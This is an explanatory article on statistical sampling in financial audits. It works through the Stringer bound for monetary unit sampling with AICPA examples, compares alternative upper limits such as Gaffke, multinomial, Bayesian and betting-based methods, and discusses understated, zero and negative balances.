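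This looks absurd until one considers how unlikely the auditor was to select those balances. A $10 balance has a 1 in 500 chance of selection when the interval is $5,000. If the sample contains one false $10 balance, the best guess is that the account contains about 500 of them, or $5,000 in all. The $20 balance had a 1 in 250 chance, so it stands for about 250 such balances, which again comes to $5,000. (These are averages over many samples. The account may really contain just one false $10 balance, in which case the auditor was unlucky to find it.)

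Auditors do not always follow this reasoning. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the sampling experts at six large firms. One expert reported that audit teams sometimes fail to project an error because it is small. Another thought that most auditors could not recalculate a projection by hand and did not understand which errors lead to large projections.

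The AICPA calls the gap between the upper limit and the projected misstatement the "allowance for sampling risk". In the table, this allowance grows from $15,000 with no errors to $18,750 with one error and $21,500 with two.

Items at least as large as the interval are certain to enter the sample, so the auditor adds their actual errors to the limit without projecting them onto unexamined items. If the two false balances had been recorded at $15,000 and $20,000 instead of $10 and $20, the limit would have been their $35,000 of known misstatement plus the basic precision of $15,000, or $50,000.

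### Partly false items

Most errors leave an item only partly wrong. The auditor could still use the table by treating every misstated item as entirely false, which would be safe but often far too pessimistic. If the only error in a sample of 100 were an item overstated by a quarter, the limit would rise from $15,000 to $23,750, the same as for a fictitious balance.

Stringer's solution was to scale down the increase. With no errors in a sample of 100, the upper limit on the share of wrong dollars is 2.95%. With one error it is 4.66%. As Swinamer explains the reasoning, the auditor keeps the first 2.95% as a worst case and treats those dollars as completely false. The auditor then gives the additional 1.71% the taint that actually appeared in the sample. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* works out the case of a single taint of 0.25:

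0.0295 + 0.25 × (0.0466 − 0.0295) = 0.0338

For the $500,000 account this gives a limit of about $16,900. With the table of confidence factors, the answer is slightly higher:

$5,000 × (3.00 + 1.75 × 0.25) = $17,188

The general formula, known as the Stringer bound, repeats this step for every error:

Upper misstatement limit = *Y* × [*p*(0) + (*p*(1) − *p*(0)) × *t*(1) + (*p*(2) − *p*(1)) × *t*(2) + …]

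Here *Y* is the total recorded amount, and *p*(*j*) is the upper limit on the share of wrong dollars when the sample contains *j* errors. The taints run in descending order, so *t*(1) is the largest taint, *t*(2) the second largest, and so on. With Poisson factors, each *p*(*j*) is the confidence factor divided by the number of selections, and the formula becomes:

Upper misstatement limit = sampling interval × [3.00 + 1.75 × *t*(1) + 1.55 × *t*(2) + 1.46 × *t*(3) + …]

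When every taint is 1, the increases add up to the ordinary confidence factor and the limit is the same as for completely false items. When there are no errors, only the 3.00 remains. Between these two cases, the limit depends on how badly misstated the items were.

The order of the taints matters because each further error raises the confidence factor by less. The first raises it by 1.75 and the fifth by only 1.36. Stringer's formula multiplies the largest taint by the largest increase, the second largest by the second largest increase and so on, regardless of the order in which the auditor found the errors. This arrangement gives the highest total, and the formula uses it as the most cautious choice because the sample provides no evidence that a particular taint belongs with a particular increase.

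The first term of the formula covers errors the auditor has not seen and sets the taint of each to 1, on the assumption that no taint is greater than 1. This can be too low if an item's true value is negative. Suppose the books show that a customer owes $100, but the company actually owes the customer $50. The misstatement is $150 and the taint is 1.5. If the account contains many such balances, its true misstatement could be above $15,000 even though no more than 3% of its dollars are in wrong items.

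The formula assumes that no taint is below zero, so it doesn't account for understatements, which would offset some of the overstatement. Auditors therefore evaluate negative taints separately.

The worst-case assumption also keeps the limit high when all the errors in the sample are slight. If an auditor finds three taints of 0.02, the formula still allows for unseen items that are completely false. This is a sensible precaution for receivables, which often include some completely false balances, but it is harder to justify for an inventory in which the likely errors are small pricing mistakes. Stringer introduced the formula as a practical device, without a proof that it would always achieve the stated confidence level.

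### A sample with six errors

The AICPA's guide applies the method to a sample with an interval of $5,000 and six overstated balances. The table below lists the errors in descending order of taint. The $10,000 balance comes last because it is larger than the interval and so needs no projection.

| Recorded amount ($) | Audited amount ($) | Taint | Projected misstatement ($) | Increase in factor | Amount added to limit ($) |
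|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 5,000 | 1.75 | 8,750 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.75 | 3,750 | 1.55 | 5,813 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.50 | 2,500 | 1.46 | 3,650 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.10 | 500 | 1.40 | 700 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 0.05 | 250 | 1.36 | 340 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | | 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| Total | | | 13,000 | | 20,253 |

For each of the first five balances, the auditor multiplies the taint by the $5,000 interval to get the projected misstatement. The $100 balance should have been $25, so its taint is 0.75 and it adds $3,750 to the projection. For the $10,000 balance, the auditor uses the actual error of $1,000. The total projected misstatement is $13,000, although the errors in the six balances come to only $1,426.

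To get the limit, the auditor multiplies each projected amount by the increase in the confidence factor, adds the $1,000 for the large balance, and then adds the basic precision:

$8,750 + $5,813 + $3,650 + $700 + $340 + $1,000 + $15,000 = $35,253

An error's size in dollars has little effect on how much it adds to the limit. Two of the balances are overstated by $50 each, but the one recorded at $50 adds $8,750 to the limit, while the one recorded at $1,000 adds $340. The $1 error in the $10 balance adds $700, nearly as much as the $1,000 error in the largest balance.

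If the auditor in this example treated the five smaller balances as completely false, the limit would be $53,600. Taking account of the taints lowers it by about $18,300. Putting the taints in ascending instead of descending order would lower it by another $2,340, to about $32,900.

The final upper limit of $35,253 is the projected misstatement of $13,000 plus a $22,253 allowance for sampling risk. Most of the allowance is the basic precision of $15,000, which would apply even if the auditor had found no errors. The AICPA describes the result as a 5% risk that the account is overstated by more than $35,253. It would be more accurate to say, as Gill's explanation implies, that the method produces a limit below the true misstatement no more than 5% of the time.

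### When the limit is too high

The tolerable misstatement for the $500,000 account is $15,000. The projected misstatement of $13,000 is below that but leaves almost no room for sampling risk, so the auditor can't accept the account on the basis of this sample. The sample doesn't prove that the account is materially misstated, since the true figure could well be under $15,000. The auditor needs either more evidence or a correction to the books.

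One option is to enlarge the sample. According to the AICPA, some auditors double it by cutting the interval in half and using the same random start. With an interval of $2,500 and a start of 2,000, the auditor selects the 2,000th, 4,500th and 7,000th dollars and so on, which includes every dollar from the original sample. (If the start is larger than the new interval, the auditor first subtracts the new interval from it.)

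Doubling the sample works best when the first one only narrowly failed. Here it could not succeed without some other change. Even if the new selections contained no errors at all, the six errors from the first sample would still count, and the limit would be:

$2,500 × (3.00 + 3.85) + $1,000 = $18,125

The 3.85 is the sum of the five taints, each multiplied by the corresponding increase in the confidence factor. The auditor would also have to allow for the added risk of a two-stage test.

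Alternatively, the auditor can test the same account in other ways, such as comparing the balances with later payments from customers. If those tests provide good evidence, the auditor can accept a higher risk from the sample and use lower confidence factors. The projected misstatement stays at $13,000, but the limit moves closer to it. At a 10% risk, the factor for a sample with no errors is 2.31 instead of 3.00, and the limit in the six-error example falls to about $30,200, which is still twice the tolerable misstatement.

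If the rest of the evidence contradicts the sample and the auditor suspects the sample was unlucky, the AICPA advises examining more items or using other procedures. Discarding the sample and drawing a new one would be much riskier, because an auditor who kept doing so would eventually draw one that passed.

If the auditor believes that the account is misstated, the auditor usually asks the company to investigate the errors and correct its books, then compares the limit after the correction with the tolerable misstatement. Correcting only the errors in the six balances would reduce the limit by $1,426, to $33,827. Writing the account down by the whole projected misstatement of $13,000 would reduce it to $22,253, which is still too high. To get the limit down to $15,000, the company would have to write off $20,253, or $7,253 more than the best estimate of the error. It is better for the company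 to find out what went wrong and look for the same mistake in the rest of the ledger. If a clerk failed to record a batch of payments, for example, the company can trace the whole batch and replace the projection with actual corrections.

The AICPA also gives an example in which the account passes despite some errors. The auditor of a fictional bank is testing $5 million of commercial loans, with a tolerable misstatement of $55,000 and a 10% risk. The auditor allows for $10,000 of expected misstatement, which leads to an interval of $17,316 and 289 selections. Because some loans are large enough to contain several selected dollars, the sample consists of 281 customers. The auditor writes to all of them, receives 200 replies, and uses other procedures to check the remaining 81 balances.

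Only two balances turn out to be wrong. One loan recorded at $9,000 should be $8,100, a taint of 0.10, and one recorded at $500 should be $480, a taint of 0.04. The projected misstatement is $1,732 + $693 = $2,425. At a 10% risk, the first two increases in the confidence factor are 1.58 and 1.44, so the limit is:

$17,316 × (2.31 + 1.58 × 0.10 + 1.44 × 0.04) = about $43,735

This is well below $55,000. The auditor concludes that both errors were ordinary mistakes and accepts the loan balance. Without the allowance for expected misstatement, either error alone would have pushed the limit over the tolerable amount.

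The auditor still keeps a record of the $2,425 and includes it when judging the financial statements as a whole.

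## How reliable the limit is, and the alternatives

The coverage of an upper limit is the percentage of samples in which the limit is at least as high as the true misstatement. A 95% limit is reliable if its coverage is at least 95%. The binomial formula guarantees this if every wrong item is completely false. Stringer's allowance for partly false items had no such guarantee, but in simulations the coverage of his limit is close to 100%. The limit is therefore usually much higher than it needs to be, and auditors reject accounts they should accept. Statisticians have proposed many tighter limits since the 1970s, some barely a quarter of Stringer's figure for the same sample.

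### What mathematicians have proved about the Stringer bound

In 1992 the statistician Peter Bickel proved a minimum coverage for samples of any size, under certain conditions on the taints. *Modified Stringer bounds* (Pap and van Zuijlen, 2000) gives this minimum as 0.95^(*n* + 1) for a 95% limit from *n* draws. For 100 draws that is about 0.6%, which is too low to be a useful guarantee.

Pap and van Zuijlen's own result is more useful but applies only to very large samples. In these, the Stringer bound comes close to:

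average taint in the sample + 1.645 × *c* ÷ √*n*

The 1.645 is the normal distribution's multiplier for a one-sided 95% limit, and *c* measures how widely the taints are spread. A limit with exactly 95% coverage would use the standard deviation of the taints in place of *c*. *c* is never smaller than the standard deviation, and the two are equal only when the taints take just two values, such as 0 and 1. In large samples, a 95% Stringer bound therefore has at least 95% coverage.

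At confidence levels below 50%, the multiplier is negative, so a larger *c* lowers the limit and the coverage is too low. Auditors do not use confidence levels that low. Even the AICPA's confidence factor of 1 corresponds to a risk of about 37%, or a confidence level of 63%.

Pap and van Zuijlen also mention a counterexample for a sample of limited size, which they found by working out the bound's exact behaviour when the wrong dollars have taints spread evenly between 0 and 1. The paper does not give the confidence level, so the example shows that the formula can fail but not that it fails at 95%. Neither result settles whether a 95% limit from 100 draws has 95% coverage, and the evidence on that question comes from simulations.

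Some Dutch researchers tried to make the bound less cautious by reversing the order of the taints, so that the smallest taint goes with the largest increase in the confidence factor. Pap and van Zuijlen showed that if the taints are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reversed formula gives a figure below the true average in at least 95% of large samples, so in that case it is a lower limit.

An older method, van Heerden's rule from 1961, is proven to give at least 95% coverage for every sample size when the draws are independent. It treats each selected dollar as either completely right or completely false, so the binomial formula applies. Pap and van Zuijlen, whose version uses a random number to classify each dollar, consider the method superior to Stringer's because its coverage approaches exactly 95% as the sample grows.

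The drawback is that the result depends more on luck. Suppose the only error in a sample of 100 is a taint of 0.25. The selected dollar has a 75% chance of being correct, which gives a limit of 2.95% of the account, and a 25% chance of being false, which gives 4.66%. The average limit is 3.38%, exactly the Stringer bound. But two auditors who examined the same balances could reach different conclusions because they selected different dollars in one of them.

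### What the caution costs

Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, measured the coverage of the Stringer bound on simulated accounts of 10,000 items. They varied the sample size from 100 to 500, the share of wrong items from 2% to 10%, and the range of the taints, and drew 1,000 samples for each combination. When the errors were scattered at random and the taints were evenly spread, the coverage of the 95% limit was at least 98.8%, and with taints between 0.1 and 0.3 it was always 100%. When only the largest items were wrong, the lowest coverage was 97.9%.

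The limits could also be far too high. Berger and colleagues compared them with the 95th percentile of the estimated misstatements, which an accurate limit should roughly match on average. For scattered errors, with 100 draws, 2% of items wrong and taints between 0.1 and 0.3, the average Stringer bound was 3.89 times that percentile. The excess shrank as errors became more common and more serious. With 500 draws, 10% of items wrong and taints between 0.5 and 0.7, the ratio was 1.08.

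The large-sample theory explains only a small part of the excess coverage. If 2% of the dollars have taints between 0.1 and 0.3, Pap and van Zuijlen's formula implies coverage of about 97% in very large samples, yet Berger and colleagues still found 100% with 500 draws. Most of the excess comes from the basic precision, which is 2.95% of the account for 100 draws, however small the taints in the sample are.

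To see what this means for an audit, suppose that 2% of the dollars in the $500,000 account belong to balances overstated by a fifth. The total misstatement is $2,000, far below the tolerable $15,000. But 100 draws have an 87% chance of finding at least one of these balances, and a single taint of 0.20 raises the limit to:

$5,000 × (3.00 + 1.75 × 0.20) = $16,750

An auditor who planned for a clean sample would therefore fail to accept this sound account 87% of the time. Reserving part of the tolerable misstatement for an expected $2,000 of errors raises the sample to 128 selections, and the account still fails about 47% of the time. When it fails, the auditor has to examine more items or ask the company to adjust its books. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* notes that this can be costly to the company, and so calls a tighter limit an important research goal.

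### Seven limits from the same sample

The next table compares seven methods on samples of 100 independent draws. Each percentage is a 95% limit on the total misstatement, as a share of the recorded total. The Gaffke and empirical-likelihood percentages are calculated from those methods' formulas, and the others come from the worked examples in *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*. The last column gives the limit for a single taint of 0.25 in dollars for the $500,000 account.

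| Method | No errors | One taint of 0.25 | Taints of 0.25 and 0.40 | One taint of 0.25, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stringer | 2.95% | 3.38% | 4.01% | 16,900 |
| Gaffke | 2.95% | 3.23% | 3.72% | 16,150 |
| Multinomial | 2.95% | 2.99% | 3.15% | 14,940 |
| Tsui (Bayesian) | 2.27% | 2.55% | 3.04% | 12,750 |
| Cox–Snell (Bayesian) | 1.18% | 1.82% | 2.48% | 9,100 |
| Moment | about 3.0% | 1.56% | 2.39% | 7,800 |
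| Empirical likelihood | none | 0.90% | 1.76% | 4,500 |

(The report's online text gives the Tsui limit for a clean sample as 0.0023, or 0.23%, but its worked steps lead to 0.0227.)

With one taint of 0.25, the projected misstatement is 0.25% of the account, or $1,250, whichever method the auditor uses. The limits differ because the methods make different assumptions about errors that the sample missed. With a tolerable misstatement of $15,000, the account fails under Stringer and Gaffke, passes narrowly under the multinomial method and passes easily under the rest.

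### Limits that allow for the worst case

Stephen Fienberg, John Neter and Robert Leitch introduced the multinomial bound in 1977. They sorted the selected dollars into 101 classes, from 0 to 100 cents wrong. They then looked for the most misstated account that still had a 5% chance of producing a sample with no more errors than the one observed, and none larger.

For a sample of 100 with one taint of 0.25, the worst such account has 96.77% of its dollars correct, 0.33% wrong by a quarter and 2.91% completely false. It has a 3.7% chance of producing a clean sample and a 1.3% chance of producing one with a single taint of 0.25, which add up to 5%. Its average taint is:

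0.25 × 0.0033 + 0.0291 = 0.0299

The limit is therefore 2.99%, only slightly above the 2.95% for a clean sample. Like the Stringer method, the multinomial method allows for completely false dollars, but it adds much less for the small error that the auditor found. In a 1985 comparison by Plante, Neter and Leitch, the multinomial bound was tighter than the Stringer bound and the bound from a third method, and its coverage was not significantly different from 95%.

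Computing power limited how many errors the method could handle. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports that the method's inventors stopped at seven errors on a large IBM mainframe, and that personal computers in 1987 could handle ten. For more errors, the auditor had to group similar taints and treat every taint in a group as equal to the largest.

The multinomial bound also has no proof of its coverage. Phan and Learned-Miller (2026), in *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers*, show how to prove coverage for a limit of this kind. The auditor uses a score to rank all possible samples from best to worst, then finds the most extreme account that would still have more than a 5% chance of producing a sample ranked at least as good as the real one. The resulting limit is valid, and no other valid limit that follows the same ranking is tighter. The 1977 rule does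 not rank all samples. For example, it does not rank one taint of 0.9 against two taints of 0.1.

This approach can also test any proposed limit, including Stringer's. A proposed limit is not valid if it is ever tighter than the best possible limit with the same ranking. A single sample where this happens would disprove the Stringer bound at a given sample size and confidence level, whereas proving it valid would mean covering every possible sample. *On the admissibility of bounds on the mean* (Learned-Miller, 2025) had already described the full set of limits that cannot be improved when the possible taints are known in advance.

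The Gaffke bound now has the strongest theoretical support of the seven. Norbert Gaffke proposed the underlying test in 2005 and conjectured that it was valid, and Vlassis and Thomas proved the conjecture in 2026. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* that the proof covers independent observations between 0 and 1 at every sample size. Taints meet these conditions if the dollars are drawn independently and there are no understatements. Fixed-interval selection does not meet them because its draws are not independent.

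To find the limit, the auditor adds one imaginary, completely false dollar to the 100 selected ones. A computer gives the 101 dollars random weights that add up to 1, with every possible set of weights equally likely, and works out the weighted average taint. The limit is the value that this average exceeds only 5% of the time. In a clean sample only the imaginary dollar has a taint, so the average is simply that dollar's weight, and the chance that it exceeds *m* is (1 − *m*)^100. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the familiar 2.95%. With one taint of 0.25, the equation becomes, almost exactly:

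(1 − *m*)^100 = 0.05 × (1 − 0.25)

The solution is 3.23%. The real calculation needs no random numbers, and *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) provides free Python and R software that finds the limit in less than a millisecond. The paper also compares Gaffke's interval with eight others, though not Stringer's, on samples of up to 30 observations. Gaffke's was the narrowest of those with at least the stated coverage.

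In large samples, the Gaffke bound also approaches the width of the ordinary normal interval, while the Stringer bound stays too wide unless the taints take only two values. Ming and colleagues found that a slightly better test than Gaffke's must exist, but their improvement has not led to a generally tighter limit. In an ordinary audit sample, the gain over Stringer can be modest, as in the one-taint example, where the limit is $16,150 and the account still fails.

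### Limits that rely on the taints in the sample

Dworin and Grimlund proposed the moment bound in 1984. When the sample contains an error, this method does not assume that unseen errors are completely false. The auditor estimates the average, variance and skewness of the projected misstatement from the taints found plus one made-up taint. The auditor then fits a gamma distribution, a curve that can lean to one side as these estimates do, to the three figures and takes its 95th percentile as the limit. In simulations, the coverage was close to 95% and the limit was about the same as the multinomial bound.

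Because of the made-up taint, an auditor who finds an overstated balance can report a lower limit than one who finds nothing wrong. Dworin and Grimlund chose the formula for this taint so that a clean sample would give nearly the same limit as Stringer's. The made-up taint is 0.81 for a clean sample, but it falls to about 0.30 after the auditor finds a taint of 0.25, which lowers the limit from about 3.0% to 1.56%.

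In 1986, Tamura and Frost published a method that fits a curve to the observed taints and simulates new samples from it. This method also gives a lower limit for a sample with one taint of 0.25 (about 1.5%) than the limit for a clean sample (2.95%). In their tests, the limit was reliable and much tighter than Stringer's when the taints followed the chosen curve.

The empirical-likelihood bound of Berger and colleagues reweights the selected dollars, without using a made-up taint or a curve. Each of the 100 selected dollars starts with a weight of 1%, which gives an average taint of 0.25% in the one-taint example. To test a higher average, the auditor shifts just enough weight to the wrong dollar to produce it. The more uneven the weights, the less plausible the average, and a standard statistical cut-off determines when to stop. In this example, the wrong dollar's weight is 3.6% at the cut-off,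 so the limit is 0.036 × 0.25, or 0.90%.

No matter how the auditor shifts the weights, the average can never include a taint larger than the largest one in the sample. Anderson and Teitlebaum criticized this mistake in 1973. If all the taints in the sample are zero, the method gives no limit.

In simulations with evenly spread taints, the empirical-likelihood bound's coverage was between 93.1% and 100%, and its limits were much lower than Stringer's. In the case where the Stringer bound averaged 3.89 times the yardstick, the empirical-likelihood bound averaged 1.20 times. But its coverage fell when Berger and colleagues made some of the wrong items completely false and gave the others mostly small taints. With 100 draws and 2% of items wrong, it was between 85.7% and 88.0%, while the Stringer bound's coverage stayed at 100%.

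About 13% of the samples at that size and error rate contained no errors, and Berger and colleagues left them out when they calculated the coverage. An auditor who drew such a sample would need some other limit. Johnson, Leitch and Neter found a similar combination of rare errors, mostly small taints and a few completely false balances in many receivables ledgers. The empirical-likelihood bound is therefore least reliable for receivables, one of the accounts where auditors most often need a limit.

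An adjusted version corrects for samples that make up a large part of the account. When 200 items came from accounts of only 700 or 1,000, the basic version's coverage was always 100%, because it did not adjust for how much of the money had already been checked. The adjusted version lowered coverage to between 90.7% and 96.1%. It is a sensible choice for small accounts with frequent errors, such as some inventories.

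### Limits that start from earlier experience

Bayesian methods combine the sample with a prior, which is a statistical description of what the auditor expected before sampling. Unlike an ordinary limit, they give the probability that this particular account is materially misstated, though that probability depends on the prior.

Cox and Snell's 1979 method uses separate priors for the share of dollars that are wrong and for their average taint. In the 1988 report's example, the auditor expects 10% of dollars to be wrong, with an average taint of 0.40. In this calculation, the prior for the share counts as ten earlier draws, including one error, and the prior for the taint counts as five earlier errors averaging 0.40.

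With one taint of 0.25 in 100 new draws, the estimated share of wrong dollars is therefore 2 ÷ 110, and the estimated average taint is (5 × 0.40 + 0.25) ÷ 6 = 0.375. Multiplying these gives a best estimate of 0.68% for the total misstatement. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures gives the 95% limit of 1.82%. The five imaginary errors influence the estimated taint much more than the one error the auditor found.

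The table below shows how the limit for the same sample changes with the prior. As in the report's example, the prior for the share of wrong dollars has a standard deviation equal to its mean, and the prior for the average taint has a standard deviation equal to half its mean.

| Expected share of wrong dollars | Expected average taint | 95% limit | On the $500,000 account ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
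| 10% | 0.40 | 1.82% | 9,100 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 3.44% | 17,200 |
| 2% | 0.40 | 1.33% | 6,700 |
| 2% | 0.80 | 2.52% | 12,600 |

Given the same evidence, an auditor who expects errors to be both common and serious gets a higher limit than Stringer's and rejects the account, while one who expects few, mild errors gets a limit less than half the tolerable misstatement.

Neter and Godfrey looked for priors that would give reliable limits for any account. According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, they found some, including the one in the first row of the table, that gave tighter limits than Stringer's with close to 95% coverage on their test accounts. They also found that the choice of prior still mattered with samples of 500, which auditors seldom exceeded at the time.

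A prior that worked on the test accounts can fail on others. Suppose 3% of the dollars in an account are completely false and the rest are correct. With the first row's prior, the Cox–Snell limit is below 3% whenever a sample of 100 contains no false dollars or only one. This happens about 19% of the time, nearly four times the stated 5% risk. The method assumes that small taints are more common than large ones, which poorly describes fictitious or already-paid balances.

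Tsui, Matsumura and Tsui suggested a prior that allows for completely false dollars. It is equivalent to about five earlier draws, with four clean, half a draw completely false and the other half spread over all the taints in between. With one taint of 0.25, the limit is 2.55%, between the Cox–Snell and multinomial figures. The prior performed well in simulations with a wide range of taints. It is a better choice than Cox and Snell's for an auditor who cannot rule out fictitious balances and has no good records of past errors.

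### Stopping at any point

All these limits depend on the auditor fixing the sample size in advance. An auditor who computes a 95% limit after every few items and stops as soon as it is acceptable has more than a 5% chance of accepting a materially misstated account, because each computation is another chance for a misleading sample to pass. A two-stage plan can allow for this, but only if the auditor fixes both stages beforehand.

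*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction by adapting an idea from election auditing to accounts with items of different values. After the auditor checks each item, the method gives a new range for the misstated share of the account. With 95% confidence, all these ranges contain the true share, so the auditor can stop at any time for any reason.

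They get these ranges by betting. Suppose the auditor wants to rule out a misstatement of 3%. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and, before examining each item, bets that its error will be smaller than expected if the account were misstated by 3%. If the account is misstated by 3%, the bets are fair, and a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The auditor can therefore rule out 3% when the money reaches $20. A computer runs the same game for many other percentages, and the range consists of those the auditor hasn't ruled out.

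For the bets to be fair, the payoff has to account for each item's chance of selection. The method does this through importance weighting, which divides the item's share of the total recorded amount by its chance of selection and multiplies the result by its taint. This keeps the average payoff right even if the auditor changes the chances of selection during the audit.

In the simplest version, the chance of selecting an item is its recorded amount divided by the total for all items not yet examined. This is monetary unit sampling without repeats. The payoff is then the taint multiplied by the share of money still unexamined. On the first draw it is just the taint, and a stake of λ changes the auditor's money by a factor of:

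1 − λ × (taint − 0.03)

The stake can be at most 1 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03, because the auditor's money must never fall below zero. At this maximum, each clean item increases the money by about 3.1%, so 99 clean items turn $1 into $20. An ordinary clean sample also requires 99 items at a 3% tolerable misstatement. But one completely false item reduces the money to zero, and after that the auditor can never rule out 3%.

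At half the maximum stake, a completely false item only halves the money, and about 45 more clean items make up the loss. But a clean account then needs 196 items instead of 99. These figures ignore the small gain from never examining the same item twice. Shekhar and colleagues set each stake according to the results so far. The guarantee holds for any stakes, as long as the auditor chooses each one before seeing the item, but poor choices make the audit longer.

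The auditor can also bound the total misstatement without statistics. The minimum is the misstatement found so far, and the maximum is that plus the whole unexamined amount. This helps most when a few items hold much of the money, because checking each one narrows the range considerably.

Shekhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated accounts that mixed large and small items. Either the large items had taints of 0.4 to 0.5 and the small ones 0.001 to 0.01, or the reverse. In all four cases, sampling by remaining value gave narrower ranges than giving every item the same chance, and the difference was greatest when only a fifth of the items were large. They then ran 500 trials of each case and counted the items needed to get a range no wider than 5% of the account. Sampling by remaining value needed far fewer, while giving every item the same chance, without using the certain minimum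 and maximum, meant examining every item.

They also showed how to shorten the audit by using an AI tool's predictions of each item's error. The guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor.

These results support sampling by value, but they are weak evidence of how long a real audit would take. Every item in the simulated accounts was at least slightly wrong, whereas most items in a receivables ledger are correct. A range 5% wide would also be of limited use to an auditor whose tolerable misstatement is 3%.

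When the auditor can set the sample size in advance, a fixed-size limit is usually tighter than one that allows early stopping. Ming and colleagues show that Gaffke's test is always at least as strong as a fixed-size test based on the best constant stake, even if the auditor chooses that stake with hindsight. In Abraham's comparison, Gaffke's intervals were 17 to 20% narrower than intervals from betting. Being able to stop early is worth a looser limit when checking an item is expensive and the auditor has little idea how many errors to expect.

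More recent work has reduced the number of checks by also adapting the sampling to where errors turn up. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed for biodiversity credits, which companies buy to fund conservation. Payments depend on records of wildlife, and mistaking a cow for a lion can raise the payment considerably. The method divides the records into groups and samples more from large groups where the effect of errors is still uncertain. It keeps drawing some records from every group in case early results were misleading.

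Lin and colleagues tried it on 33,403 records from Kenya, aiming to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. It needed a median of 603 expert checks, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that also allows stopping at any time. They also tested two versions of Shekhar and colleagues' method on these records and three other sets of labels. The new method needed the fewest checks on three of the four sets. On the fourth, one version of Shekhar and colleagues' method had a lower median but reached the target within the budget in only three-quarters of the runs. None of the four sets was a financial ledger. The new method counts each record equally when it estimates the share of wrong labels, so an auditor would have to add recorded amounts to the calculation.

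## Understated, missing, zero and negative items

The Stringer bound doesn't allow for the negative taints of understated items, and an item's chance of selection falls with its recorded value. An item recorded at zero or missing from the list has no chance of being selected. Negative balances cause a separate problem because they disrupt the running total that the auditor selects from.

### How an item drops out of the sample

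A customer owes a company $1,000, and the auditor's sampling interval is $5,000. This table shows what happens as the amount in the books falls.

| Amount in the books ($) | Chance of selection | Misstatement ($) | Taint | Projected misstatement if selected ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 10% | −500 | −1 | −5,000 |
| 100 | 2% | −900 | −9 | −45,000 |
| 10 | 0.2% | −990 | −99 | −495,000 |
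| 0 | none | −1,000 | undefined | none |
| Not on the list | none | −1,000 | undefined | none |

When the books show $10, the misstatement is 10 − 1,000 = −$990. Dividing that by the recorded $10 gives a taint of −99, or −9,900%, and multiplying the taint by the $5,000 interval gives a projection of −$495,000. The projection from this one customer is almost as large as the whole $500,000 account in the earlier examples.

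The projection is still correct on average, since 0.2% of −$495,000 is −$990. But if the ledger contains 50 such customers, it is understated by $49,500, and no sample will give an estimate close to that figure. About nine samples in ten will include none of these customers and project no understatement, and nearly all the rest will project an understatement of $495,000.

A more basic problem is that the upper limit does not limit understatement. A clean sample of 100 limits the recorded dollars in wrong items to about $15,000, at a 5% risk. But if the books show $15,000 of items at a tenth of their true value, those items are understated by $135,000, and at a hundredth, by nearly $1.5 million.

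The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) therefore tells auditors in its *Financial Audit Manual* to use MUS when an item cannot be wrong by more than the amount selected. Methods from other fields have similar restrictions. For example, "penny sampling", described in *Sample Design for Medicaid and Healthcare Audits* (2018), treats each penny paid to a healthcare provider as a sampling unit and works only if all the errors are overpayments.

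Selection and evaluation both fail for an item recorded at zero. The auditor can still see the item and decide to check it separately. The AICPA notes that a customer with a zero balance is a legitimate item to sample, unlike an account number the company has never assigned.

An item missing from the list is harder to deal with because the auditor cannot select it. Comparing the list with the control total will reveal a balance that someone dropped when copying the ledger, but not a sale that nobody recorded, because that sale is missing from the total too.

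The next table shows how much this matters for a material error. It uses the Poisson approximation and assumes 100 independent draws from the $500,000 account, which contains a total understatement of $15,000 spread over many small items.

| Recorded amount as a share of true value | Recorded dollars in the understated items ($) | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 45,000 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 15,000 | 5% |
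| 25% | 5,000 | 37% |
| 10% | 1,667 | 72% |
| 1% | 152 | 97% |
| 0% | 0 | 100% |

Slight understatements are easy to find because the items still have many recorded dollars. Items recorded at half their true value are as hard to find as completely false ones, so the risk of missing them is the 5% that the auditor planned for. The risk rises quickly for items recorded at less than half. An auditor has some protection against small pricing mistakes in either direction, but very little against a misplaced decimal point that turns $1,000 into $10.

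### Negative balances

A customer who has paid in advance may have a negative balance, which means the company owes the customer money. Leaving such balances in the list can keep other items from being selected. In the adding-machine method with a $5,000 interval, the running total is between −5,000 and −1 before the auditor adds the next balance. A credit of $3,000 lowers it to between −8,000 and −3,001. If the next balance is $2,000, the total can reach at most −1,001, so the auditor never selects that balance, which should have had a 40% chance of selection.

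Negative items also cause errors in evaluation. If the books show that the company owes a customer $500 when it really owes $2,000, net receivables are overstated by $1,500. Dividing $1,500 by the recorded −$500 gives a taint of −3, so the overstatement looks like an understatement.

Auditors take credit balances out of the list for this reason, and can sample them separately by size, ignoring the minus sign. Credit balances also arise from different transactions, which the AICPA gives as another reason to separate them. Ordinary receivables come from sales on credit, while many credit balances are really liabilities and may need a different kind of test.

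Separating the credits fixes the running total, but it doesn't make understated credits easier to find. The company in the example owes $2,000 but has recorded only $500, so the credit has a 10% chance of selection instead of 40%. If there are many credits, the auditor needs another record of what customers have paid. The AICPA recommends the method for receivables only when unapplied credits, such as payments the company has not yet matched to an invoice, are insignificant.

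### Why receivables suit the method better than payables

For assets, auditors mainly worry about overstatement. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* explains that an auditor wants a reliable lower limit on an asset's true value because overstating it may lead to legal liability. For liabilities such as accounts payable, the money a company owes its suppliers, auditors mainly worry about understatement, because a company looks healthier if it leaves out some of its debts.

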